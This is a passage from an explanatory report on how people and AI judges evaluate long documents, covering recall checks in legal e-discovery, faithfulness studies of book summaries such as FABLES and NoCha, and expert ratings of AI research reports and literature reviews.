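Both experiments used skilled assessors, and the first used a reference that nobody could have skewed to favour a team. But both replayed old labels instead of collecting new judgments from people using the software, and people may judge a document differently when they see it in a different order. Christman's judgments were also used both to train the software and to grade it.

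Grossman and Cormack report that systems with high recall overall also had high recall for each subtopic, both in their tests and at TREC 2016. This is some evidence against another worry, that software trained on one kind of relevant document will overlook other kinds.

### Courts and validation

Courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia approved technology-assisted review between 2012 and 2016, citing the 2011 study directly or through earlier rulings. In the British case, the judge found no evidence that the software made disclosure less accurate than manual review or keyword searches. The courts accepted the method in principle but didn't settle how a company should prove that a particular review was good enough.

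A common mistake is to measure recall for only part of the process. In the American case *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, the company handing over documents promised 75% recall and later reported 81%. That figure covered only the software's selection step. Reviewers then read the selected documents and handed over only those they judged relevant. If they recognised 70% of the relevant documents in that selection, which Grossman and Cormack consider likely, overall recall was 0.81 × 0.70, or 57%.

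Each further stage lowers recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) gives an example in which keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and people recognise 75% of the relevant documents the software found. Overall recall is then 42%, although no stage looks bad on its own.

To catch such losses, their 2020 guide recommends sampling the result of every stage. A typical check draws 400 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that they rejected, and 1,600 that the software excluded. An independent reviewer then judges all 2,400 in shuffled order, without knowing which group each came from, since knowing might bias the reviewer toward confirming the earlier decisions.

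Even sampling the excluded documents can give only a rough estimate of recall. If the software excluded a million documents and none of the 1,600 sampled is relevant, it could still have missed up to about 2,300 relevant ones. If the company found 5,000 relevant documents, its recall could be anywhere from about 68% to 100%.

Recall also counts every document equally, but the one that decides the case may look unlike the rest. Grossman and Cormack advise examining any relevant documents that turn up in samples of the discarded documents, and running extra searches for unusual ones. Stopping may be reasonable if the missed documents only repeat what the company has already found, but if any of them reveals something new, the review should continue whatever the estimated recall.

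### Language models as first reviewers

Older software needs labelled examples, but a language model can start from written instructions like those senior lawyers already write for human reviewers. *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 study from two companies in the industry, gave such instructions to GPT-4 in a live legal matter and described this as the first test of its kind.

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues) later compared a commercial tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, with human decisions on 1,600 documents from a past case. The tool's recall was above 80% and its precision was about 85%. It was less consistent at identifying which legal issues a document concerned.

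In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a more ambitious comparison, using 45,004 documents from opioid lawsuits. A document was relevant only if it bore on whether a company had obeyed federal law, so mentioning opioid sales wasn't enough. aiR labelled every document in one review, while in the other, older ranking software chose documents for a team of 24 lawyers. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either review.

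Keeling's *Results Are In*, published by the company that sells aiR, reports that the language model found 88% of the relevant documents (its recall), while the lawyers found 64%. Using the model took 18 hours of lawyers' time instead of 1,123. Its precision, the share of the documents it selected that were relevant, was lower, at 29% compared with the lawyers' 39%. Elusion, the share of discarded documents that were relevant, was 1% for aiR and 3% for the lawyers. But only about 7% of all the documents were relevant, so even discarding every document would have given an elusion of just 7%.

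In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that the two recall figures measure different things. The 64% counts only documents that the older software selected and the lawyers then approved, while the 88% counts everything aiR selected. The table compares recall under the same conditions.

| | aiR | Older software |
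|---|---|---|
| Lawyers must approve each document | 59.5% | 64% |
| No approval needed | 88% | 97% |

The lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and this limited recall whichever software they used. The 97% isn't impressive, because the older software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and by the expert's standard roughly nine in ten of those were irrelevant. A better rival was a program trained on the lawyers' labels for just 2,000 documents, which roughly matched aiR on both recall and precision. (Cormack and Grossman hold a patent on that method.)

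The reanalysis undermines the claim that the language model was better at finding documents, but not the claim that it needed far less human time than the 24 lawyers. The sample also contained only 73 relevant documents, so the true value behind the 88% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 94%.

After the blind review, the expert looked again at 151 documents that aiR had marked relevant and the expert hadn't. With aiR's reasons on screen, the expert changed 10 decisions. This suggests that a language model can help a reviewer find overlooked evidence, although some of the changes may have come simply from being asked to look again. A fairer test would also include documents on which the expert and aiR had agreed.

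In *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, an outlook for 2026, the law firm Winston & Strawn noted that courts had not yet decided whether companies may rely on generative AI for final relevance decisions, or how they should measure its errors. The firm expected the first rulings on such questions in 2026.

### From many documents to one

Discovery is easier to divide than most long work because people can usually judge one email without reading the others, which is why 225 lawyers could share a review. Some emails can't be judged alone, such as one that says only "do it" in reply to another message. Passages in a long report normally depend on each other, and labelling them one at a time would miss contradictions between them.

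The same methods would help find every passage on a given subject. If an assistant claims that a 900-page transcript never mentions a certain bank account, software could rank the pages by how likely they are to mention it. A person could then read the highest-ranked pages and a random sample of the rest. As in discovery, the check would miss some relevant pages at each stage.

A program that weighs words can find emails about a subject such as football, because they share words that other emails lack. It is poorly suited to finding false claims, because a wrong dose can appear in exactly the same words as a right one. A single report may also be too short for the method, since the stopping rule requires at least 1,000 rejected items and a 40-page report might contain only 300 claims.

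Discovery also has a fixed collection to check for omissions. A missed email is somewhere on the company's servers, and a large enough sample of the discarded documents will show whether many relevant ones were missed. A research report could have left out something from any published study, including studies its author's search never returned, so a sample of the sources the author rejected would cover only some of the possible omissions.

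## Faithfulness of summaries to whole books

Checking one sentence in a summary of a novel may require knowing the whole book. For example, no single page can prove that a woman never forgives her brother. OpenAI paid people to read whole novels for its experiment with recursive summarising, but few evaluators can afford to do this. A cheaper option is to hire people who have already read the book.

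### Hiring people who know the book

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked which recent books they had read. The researchers bought electronic copies of 26 of those books, which averaged 121,000 tokens, or roughly 94,000 words. Nearly all were published in 2023 or 2024, so the AI systems were unlikely to have been trained on them.

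Five AI systems each summarised every book, and GPT-4 divided the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers saw the claims for each book next to its searchable text. They marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence where they could. They also commented on each summary as a whole.

Judging the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and paid $200. The whole dataset cost $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim. Reading one of these books takes about six hours at the average speed for fiction, so hiring people who had already read it saved only about a third of the combined reading and judging time. The saving would be closer to three-quarters if each person had only one summary to check.

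Most claims were judged by only one reader. For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second person who had read them, and the two readers gave the same label to 91% of 115 claims (kappa 0.62). Those 115 claims are less than 4% of the total. The 91% is also less impressive than it looks, because most claims were faithful. If there had been only two labels and both readers had marked the same number of claims as faulty, these figures would mean that each marked about 15 and that only 10 of those were the same claims.

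To check whether readers contradicted themselves, the researchers also compared the first and last summaries each reader judged for five books. They found 46 pairs of equivalent claims, and the reader gave both claims in each pair the same label. This suggests that the labels weren't arbitrary. But the check can't reveal errors of memory, because someone who misremembers a scene will probably misjudge it the same way twice.

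### What made claims hard to check

Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of the claims that readers had marked unfaithful. About 70% of the errors concerned an event or the state of a character or relationship. Readers could refute 37% of the claims directly from the book, but refuting another 50% required combining several facts or recognising that nothing in the book supported the claim.

One claim about Emma Cline's novel *The Guest* was that the main character, Alex, attends a gathering at Victor's house. In the book, the gathering is explicitly at Helen's house, so a reader who finds the scene can reject the claim at once.

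The other claim was that Alex and a character called Jack bond over their shared experiences. The reader rejected it because the two have no shared experiences. Jack comes from a wealthy home, and the book reveals little about Alex's background but shows that her life is nothing like his. To check the claim, a reader has to combine what the novel shows about each of them and be confident that no other scene gives them something in common. Someone who had read only ten pages might well find the claim plausible.

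Often, no single passage supported a claim about a book's themes. One reader could tell immediately whether a claim like "The book grapples with the scars of colonialism" was true, but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. Another remarked, "I could recite the entire book," when faced with very general claims.

Even when readers found a quotation, it often wasn't enough for someone who hadn't read the book to judge the claim. GPT-4 Turbo also did worse with the readers' quotations than with the full text. The readers' work is therefore hard to audit, because an outsider must either trust them or read the book.

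Readers also sometimes relied on knowledge from outside the book. In the data published by Kim and colleagues, one summary called the novel *Wildfire* the first in its series. The reader marked this as unfaithful because *Wildfire* is the second, but noted that the book doesn't mention this. The claim is false, but "impossible to verify" would have been the stricter label.

In the overall comment on the same summary, that reader called the claims factual. People may often overlook a few errors when they judge a summary as a whole. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of short summaries, mostly of news, that people had labelled as faithful or not. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. They had five language models judge each sentence separately. In two of the collections, people's labels matched the average of the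 sentence judgments better than they matched the usual definition, whichever model did the judging. The results for the other two were mixed.

Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had rejected the same sentence. A person checked 78 of the rejected sentences against the source and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. A book summary with 24 claims has more places for such errors than these summaries did, which is a good reason to ask readers about each claim. When readers judged each claim, no more than five of the 130 summaries in FABLES were entirely faithful.

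### Faithful summaries that leave things out

Content selection is the choice of what to include in a summary. The readers' overall comments can show whether a summary left out something important, which checking its claims one by one can't do.

| System | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 81% |
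| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 65% |

These systems are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But the table shows that a faithfulness score can't replace a judgment of content selection. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had the same share of faithful claims, yet readers complained more often about omissions in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries.

Readers complained most often that the summaries left out events. They also complained about missing details, such as the fact that two characters in the fantasy romance *Divine Rivals*, Carver and Roman, are the same person.

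Some summaries emphasized the wrong parts of a book. Readers found that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries focused too much on the ending. Other systems covered acknowledgements and author biographies. When summarizing one fantasy novel, GPT-4 Turbo invented a subplot about an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator, apparently because the book's last pages mentioned the author's social media accounts.

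The omission figures are rough. Readers wrote free comments instead of working through a list of important events, so they probably didn't mention every omission. A summary of a few hundred words has to leave out nearly all of a novel, and readers may disagree about what matters most. With one reader per book, the figures mix a summary's faults with that reader's preferences.

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) measures how many of a book's key facts a summary contains, separately from the summary's faithfulness. It reports that sentences unrelated to any key fact were notably less faithful. Systems that include unimportant details may therefore also be more likely to misstate them.

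### The limits of reading for pleasure

The people who judged the FABLES summaries said they had read the books for their own enjoyment, perhaps months earlier, and the researchers did not check. The instructions said they should have read the book closely but should not expect to reread it. They could search the text, but readers are likely to search only when a claim seems doubtful, so they could miss a false claim that fits what they remember. Nobody planted errors among the claims, so the share of false claims the readers caught is unknown.

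The readers' tastes also determined which books the study covered. Of the 26 books, 12 were at least partly romances and another 8 were mysteries or thrillers. Only one, David Grann's *The Wager*, was non-fiction. Results from these books may not apply to a dense historical work, let alone a technical report.

The method would also be hard to extend to most of the long documents that people need summarised, because people rarely read documents such as 900-page court transcripts for pleasure. The nearest equivalent might be a lawyer who worked on the case, or a scientist who has already reviewed the paper being summarised. They know the source well, but they are expensive and may have a stake in how the summary presents it.

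Reader reviews are a much larger source of opinions from people who have finished a book. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) collected average ratings and reviews for 600 new books, 23 times as many as FABLES covers. These books also averaged 121,000 tokens. The reviewers were judging whether a story was good and had not been asked to check a summary, so their reviews can't establish that a particular claim is false. The reviews could help show which characters and events readers cared about, which is relevant to content selection.

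Yang and Jin also tested ways for a model to rate a whole book, and one of the better methods was to rate a summary of the book. That method relies on the summary being faithful, so the summary would still need the kind of checking that FABLES did.

### Models as checkers

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could replace the human readers, using 723 claims from seven of the books. Claude 3 Opus did best when it received the entire book along with each claim. It caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly rejected 31 of the 654 faithful ones, for an F1 of 0.58 on unfaithful claims. Checking a claim this way cost about $1.50, almost as much as using human readers.

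Claude 3 Opus was even less useful as a checker on the best summaries, which were its own. Of the 141 claims from these summaries, only one was unfaithful. Claude missed it and wrongly rejected seven others.

These results are for models from early 2024. Much of the later evidence comes from tests in which researchers write true and false claims about a book instead of looking for mistakes in generated summaries. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) introduced one such test, NoCha, in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. Readers of 67 books, nearly all recent novels, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one almost identical false claim.

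One pair of claims on the NoCha website concerns Robert Jackson's *Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. She can't because the "key" is actually a cure for poisoning. A model gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

Karpinska and colleagues had readers examine 121 of the pairs of claims and found that 48% required reasoning about the whole book. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs right, where a pair counted only if both claims were judged correctly. Other people who had read six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels on single claims, or 97%. If those claims formed 76 pairs, people would have scored about 95% or more by the rule used for the models.

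Models improved quickly on NoCha. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4%. That August, *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) described NoCha's public portion as "largely conquered". However, that portion covers classic novels, and models have probably seen both the novels and many discussions of them in training. High scores there don't show that a model can check claims about a book it hasn't seen.

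Claims written by people who know a book also seem to be harder than claims written by models. Pham and colleagues had models write pairs of true and false claims from chapter outlines, at about 5 cents per claim, compared with the $1.70 they estimate for a human-written one. A small model they trained on these claims got 76% of new pairs of the same kind right, but only 32% of NoCha's. One likely reason is that readers write about details the outlines leave out.

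PRELUDE compares people and models under unequal conditions. Models had to decide whether an invented backstory for a character was consistent with a novel. The annotators who set the correct answers had read the novels several times, spent about ten minutes on each backstory, and agreed with a kappa of 0.78. People scored 81.7 on part of the test, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 on all of it. The model got that score without the text of the novel, relying on what it had learned in training, so the wide gap doesn't show how it would have done with the whole book available.

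### Results from 2026

In *SagaScale* (2026), 12 models answered questions about complete novels. Most struggled, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Giving a model the full text could work far better than giving it selected passages. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested how reliably seven models could report a novel's plot, its fictional world and how much time passes. None remained reliable beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of the average book in FABLES.

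*LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a summary contained errors, a task closer to that of a FABLES reader. Half of the 600 summaries, which covered Chinese novels and chapters from English books, contained errors. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed summaries that a model rejected and the share of sound ones that it accepted. Guessing would score 0.50.

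| Model | Source of about 16,000 tokens | Source of about 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek's score didn't fall as the source got longer, so length alone doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Its score at the longest length was 0.83, but with 100 summaries at that length, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.90. A score of 0.83 is still too low for unsupervised use. If 10 of 100 summaries were flawed, a model that was right 83% of the time on both flawed and sound summaries would catch about 8 of the flawed ones and wrongly reject about 15 of the sound ones.

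*LongNovel* doesn't include a fair human score for comparison. Two annotators checked 204 of the summaries and reached an agreement of 0.90 on which ones contained errors, but they could compare each flawed summary with a sound one. Many of the errors were also deliberate, added by using models to rewrite summaries that people had written. Such errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a summariser makes by accident.

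Studies of shorter documents have found other weaknesses in automatic checkers. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, changed the order of the source documents that GPT-4o used to check summaries. This changed GPT-4o's accuracy by almost 8 percentage points on one dataset, where the original order was random. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, found that advanced checkers caught more of the errors in summaries by older systems but struggled with false alarms.

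For recent novels, people who know the book still seem to be a better reference than models. The second readers in NoCha agreed with 97% of its labels, and no model in these studies came close to that on new books. But newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and none of the studies tested the latest models and experienced readers on the same claims from real summaries. The readers' advantage may be smaller now than the published scores suggest.

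A model could still help a reader by flagging claims to check, especially if the reader finished the novel a year ago and has forgotten some of it. The reader would have to decide which flagged claims were wrong, and couldn't assume that the rest were right.

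## Overall quality: experts judging research reports and literature reviews

A judge can check a summary against the book it summarises, but an AI research report has no single source to check against, because the system chooses its sources from the web or a library of papers. Some questions have an answer key, such as which material has a given set of physical properties. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a contrasting example: "I want to change careers to something with strong future growth." Nobody could write an answer key for that request, because a good answer depends on who is asking and may be out of date within a year.

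A judge has to weigh whether a report covers what matters, reasons soundly, stays on the subject, cites sources that support it, and helps the person who asked. These qualities can conflict. Sharma and colleagues report that Google's Gemini system produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy (about 90 accurate and 21 inaccurate), while Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy (about 28 and 3). A researcher who will check every source might prefer Gemini's output, while someone who plans to act on the report without checking might prefer Perplexity's.

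### Five experts and six systems

Hwang and colleagues measured how well experts agree when judging such reports. They hired five experts through Upwork, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, at about $31 an hour. For each of 200 computer science questions, two experts separately ranked reports from three of six systems, with ties allowed. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, so all 400 would have cost about $10,000.

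Each ranking of three reports gives three pairwise comparisons. The two experts gave the same answer (first better, second better or tie) for 55% of the 600 pairs. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit when only one expert declared a tie. That can't be right as described, because half credit for all the remaining 45% would bring the total to only 77.5%.

Hwang and colleagues used the experts' rankings to test ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores reports on coverage, relevance and two aspects of citation quality. The combined score matched an expert's verdict on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as two experts matched each other. The automatic ranking agreed more closely with the experts' ranking for the six systems (Kendall's tau of 0.40) than for individual reports (0.25). Counting only the pairs on which both experts agreed raised these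 figures to 0.60 and 0.36.

With only six systems, a single one can change the result a lot, even though averaging over many questions cancels out some of the noise in single verdicts and should make systems easier to rank. The experts ranked Elicit fifth, while the automatic score ranked it second, and leaving it out raises the system-level tau from 0.40 to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had put all reports into the same format and suspect that this made Elicit's reports less appealing.

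### One quality at a time

In two smaller studies, Hwang and colleagues had experts rate each report's coverage, relevance and citations before ranking it, because a preference between two reports doesn't show which quality decided it. The ratings doubled the time to 90 minutes per set. In the first study, four experts picked 20 questions in or near their own fields. In the second, all five experts wrote 25 questions of their own on topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often the automatic scores and the experts gave the same result for a pair of reports.

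| Automatic score | Chosen questions: overall preference | Chosen questions: rating of the same quality | Own questions: overall preference | Own questions: rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25% | 58% | 25% | 60% |
| Relevance | 32% | 43% | 23% | 55% |
| Share of claims fully supported | 43% | 63% | 49% | 53% |
| Share of citations that support their claim | 53% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
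| All four combined | 65% | 67% | 57% | 59% |

The automatic coverage score matched experts' ratings of coverage much better than it matched overall preferences. A developer who tested it only against overall preferences would have thought it worthless, so a score for one quality is best tested against human judgments of that quality.

Hwang and colleagues also conclude that the AI judge resembles a researcher from a neighbouring field more than a specialist, because agreement on the combined score was lower when experts had written the questions. The evidence for this is weak, since the two studies contain only 60 and 75 pairs and a gap of 8 points could easily be chance. The studies also used different questions, and the second used another system in place of Elicit.

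### Why agreement figures are hard to compare

Hwang and colleagues report 55% agreement between experts on their own benchmark. Among similar benchmarks, they list 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench, 84% for ResearchQA and a kappa of 0.87 for DeepResearchGym. These figures are not directly comparable, because benchmarks can treat ties differently and only the kappa is corrected for chance.

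Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. It rose to 73% when Hwang and colleagues counted only comparisons between their best and worst systems, but was 55% between the two best. High agreement on a benchmark can therefore result from careful experts or from the inclusion of some obviously bad reports. This is a problem for developers, who usually want to compare a new system with one that is nearly as good.

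### The same report under three protocols

Suppose a hospital asks two AI systems whether it should start using a drug. One writes a clear, well-organised report of 300 claims that recommends the drug. The report gives the wrong dose, gets two dates wrong, and leaves out that the drug can damage the liver. The other system's report is clumsy but has no serious faults.

A rater who reads both might well prefer the clear one, unless they notice the dose or already know about the liver damage.

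An expert-written checklist could include the liver damage, and the clear report would then fail that item no matter who applied the list. But its total score may still be high. Sharma and colleagues give each item a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. They add up the weights of the items a report satisfies, with half credit for partial success, and divide by the sum of the positive weights. If the positive weights total 75 and the liver damage has a weight of 5, a report that satisfies every other positive item scores 93%. The wrong dose would also go undetected if the checklist only required the report to state a dose.

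Someone who checks every claim against its source would probably find the wrong dose but would miss the omission. The report would score 99%, with 3 errors in 300 claims.

| Protocol | Approximate human time | Wrong dose | Missing liver damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Half an hour for two reports | Found if the rater notices it | Found if the rater already knows of it |
| Expert-written checklist | 28 hours to prepare, plus marking | Found if an item states the right dose | Found if the list includes it |
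| Claim-by-claim check | 10 hours, at two minutes a claim | Probably found | Not found |

The hospital should probably check that the report mentions everything on a short list of required points, and verify the claims that could hurt someone if wrong. A developer who wants to rank ten systems across hundreds of questions may reasonably settle for preference judgments.

### What checklists cost and what they miss

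The 28 hours per question in the table come from ResearchRubrics, which took more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 questions and 2,593 checklist items. One person drafted each question and its items, a second reviewed them with the first, and a third did a final review. Much of the value is in items that cover things the question doesn't mention. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should cover side effects or costs even if nobody asked. The questions and checklists can also be reused, so if 20 systems answer the same question, the 28 hours of preparation come to less than an hour and a half per report.

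Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong scientific or technical background who is good at designing tasks. Their experts worked only on subjects they knew but weren't specialists in each question, so they could easily have left out something that only a specialist would expect. No report would then lose marks for omitting it.

Longer reports also scored somewhat higher, with correlations between length and score of 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems tested. They may contain more of the items on the lists, or judges may be more generous to them. Sharma and colleagues point out that separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies length while keeping the information the same.

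Having a model write the first draft of the checklists can reduce the work. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) spent over 1,500 hours on the 100 questions in *LiveResearchBench*, including a survey of what users want. GPT-5 drafted the checklists, and several groups of experts reviewed them. Sharma and colleagues object that people who review a machine's list may anchor on it. Reviewers can easily see that an item is badly worded, but nothing on the page prompts them to think of an item the model left out.

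Checklist items can also reward a report for giving an answer without testing whether the answer is right. One question in LiveResearchBench asks about the American market for business AI services, and one of its nine checklist items is whether the report gives the market's size for 2024 and 2025. A report with an invented figure would pass this item, though the benchmark checks for factual errors and bad citations separately.

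Wang and colleagues used checklists because their AI judges agreed with people less than 60% of the time when asked for a single rating out of ten. The judges often rated a report as well written overall without checking closely for errors.

But more detailed lists aren't always better. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports. Each rating took an hour and a half on average, about six times as long as Hwang's experts spent per report. Han and colleagues then tested five AI judges under increasingly detailed instructions, and measured how often the judges ranked two reports on the same question in the same order as the experts did.

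| Instructions to the AI judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Give one overall score | 66% |
| Score five broad qualities | 80% |
| Score 101 detailed items | 78% |
| Score the items, with an expert's notes on the question | 84% |

Going from five broad qualities to 101 items didn't help. The expert's notes on what a good answer to each question must contain did seem to help. But the sample has only 45 pairs of reports, so the difference between 78% and 84% is about three pairs. The two experts agreed with each other on 79% of pairs. The AI judges could exceed 79% because Han and colleagues compared them with the average of the two experts' ratings, which is less erratic than either rating alone.

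People agreed more when the question was narrow. Han and colleagues had evaluators extract every claim from two reports, which gave 728 claims, and two people then checked 100 of them against the cited sources. Their kappa was 0.80, compared with 0.43 for the experts who chose between whole reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. The sources supported 82 of the claims and failed to support 5. (The instructions had a third label for sources that wouldn't open, which presumably accounts for the rest.)

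### Literature reviews

To judge a literature review's coverage, a reader has to know about papers that the review doesn't mention. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026) cautions that non-experts may lack the knowledge to judge AI-written reviews, and this lack matters most when they judge coverage.

For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. Each researcher saw two unlabelled literature reviews side by side. Some of the reviews were written by people and others by AI systems. For each of five qualities, the researchers chose the better review, called a tie, or said that both were bad. They could look up papers as they judged, and were warned not to mistake a long list of citations for good coverage.

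The researchers made about 3,000 such comparisons. AI-written reviews won 23% of their matches against human-written ones (208 of 904, not counting matches without a winner). The best general system, GPT-5.2, came closest to the human reviews on support for claims. It was furthest behind on suggestions for future research, followed by structure, meaning how well a review explains how different lines of work relate. Two systems built for literature reviews came closer to the human reviews overall. Based on Zhao and colleagues' chess-style ratings, the better of the two would win about 39% of matches against human reviews. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results may understate what current systems can do.

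Experts in a field can notice omissions that checking a review's citations one by one would miss. In one of the study's comparisons, two AI systems reviewed research on dopamine and reward. The expert preferred one review for coverage because the other didn't explain that scientists still have no unified account of how the dopamine circuit works.

Agreement between experts varied widely by quality:

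| Quality | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 86% |
| Coverage | 83% |
| Structure | 64% |
| Support for claims | 56% |
| Suggestions for future research | 56% |

Support for claims ought to be the most factual of these. Han's evaluators agreed well about it, but they only had to check one claim against one source. Zhao's experts had to judge which of two whole reviews supported its claims better, and two experts who looked up different citations could reasonably disagree. The high agreement on overall usefulness may partly reflect easy comparisons, since some systems were far weaker than others.

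The experts ranked the human-written reviews first of ten, but a Qwen model used as a judge with simple instructions ranked them eighth. It agreed with another AI judge on support for claims 75% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, which suggests that both models favored the same surface features. Giving the Qwen model examples of expert judgments brought its ranking much closer to the experts'.

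Vague writing can also hide weak support from a human reader. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers compared several reviews they had made with different amounts of AI help. The review the AI system had produced mostly on its own seemed competent at first, but its statements were so general that a reader could hardly trace them to particular papers. The researchers knew which review was which, so this is weaker evidence than a blind comparison.

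### Reports, spreadsheets and other professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, extended expert comparisons to 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Experienced professionals contributed tasks from their own work, with the documents or spreadsheets they had produced. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared these with AI-made versions without knowing which was which. (Some could probably guess. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.)

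An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, while doing the task took 404 minutes. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. That result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current models.

Grading time reduces how much time a professional can save by using such work. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than a person, and that version beat the human's 39% of the time. Suppose a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough, which happens in the other 61% of cases. The average time is then about 5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 0.61 × 404 for redoing the task. That totals 360 minutes, only 11% less than the 404 minutes the task takes without GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this leaves out the consequences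 of catastrophic mistakes. The estimate also depends on the reviewer recognising bad work, which the rest of the evidence on long documents gives reason to doubt.

The experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, compared with 55% in Hwang's study, but most of that gap could come from the scoring rules. Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner, while Hwang's study gave none. Experts choosing at random among the three answers would score 56% by the first rule and 33% by the second. On that assumption, experts in both studies covered about a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The actual chance levels depend on how often experts declared ties.

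Patwardhan and colleagues also asked new experts to rate GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. The experts most often judged it usable but not as good as the human's. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and catastrophic about 3% of the time. A win rate doesn't distinguish between these losses, although a hospital or law firm would care far more about the catastrophic ones.

Later researchers have reused the tasks with AI judges because experts are expensive. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), the judge was a small Gemini model, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

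Experts have also compared AI and human peer reviews of single papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human reviewer's for 48.6% of papers, and at least as good as the worst human reviewer's for 73.4%. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than human reviewers, but their points were less often correct. Which kind of review is more useful depends on how much time an editor has to find and remove incorrect points.

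### Error or a difference in needs?

When two experts prefer different reports, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things from a report. Evaluators can reduce mistakes by giving raters more time and clearer instructions, or by taking a majority vote. But if readers have different needs, evaluators who take a majority vote ignore what the minority needs.

There is good evidence that some disagreement is error. When the archivist Roger Christman judged the same emails twice, he didn't fully agree with himself. In the re-examination of GPT-5's losses, raters judged GPT-5's version better than the human's in about 23% of the new ratings. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 disagreements with the AI judge about whether a passage was relevant, and the experts stood by their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. On questions outside their deepest expertise, they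 often switched to the AI judge's answer after reading its reasons, although some may have deferred to a confident explanation.

The same experiments also provide evidence of real differences. On questions they had written themselves, experts were less likely to switch and tended to call the disagreement subjective. Hwang's experts also seemed to value different things. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations fully supported the claims. With five experts and a few dozen comparisons each, some of these patterns may be due to chance, but it's plausible that readers differ in this way.

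If readers consistently differ in what they prefer, an average can be misleading. Suppose 60% of readers always prefer a short report and 40% always prefer an exhaustive one. The short report wins 60% of comparisons, as it would if every reader only slightly preferred it. A reward model trained on those choices would learn a slight preference for short reports, and 40% of readers would get something they consistently dislike. It would be better to say who the report is for and choose raters who resemble that reader. Hwang and colleagues similarly recommend specialists for judgments that need deep knowledge, and researchers from neighbouring fields when the aim is to predict what a general user would think.

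Different needs can't explain every disagreement, because a wrong dose is wrong for every reader. Asking raters for their reasons helps to separate mistakes from differences in need. A second person can verify "it omits the liver damage," while "it's too long" mostly reflects the rater's preference. Evaluators could also have the same experts judge the same pairs again a month later. Experts who change their choice were probably unsure or careless the first time, but two who repeat their opposite choices probably want different things from a report.

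## Reviewable size: large code changes

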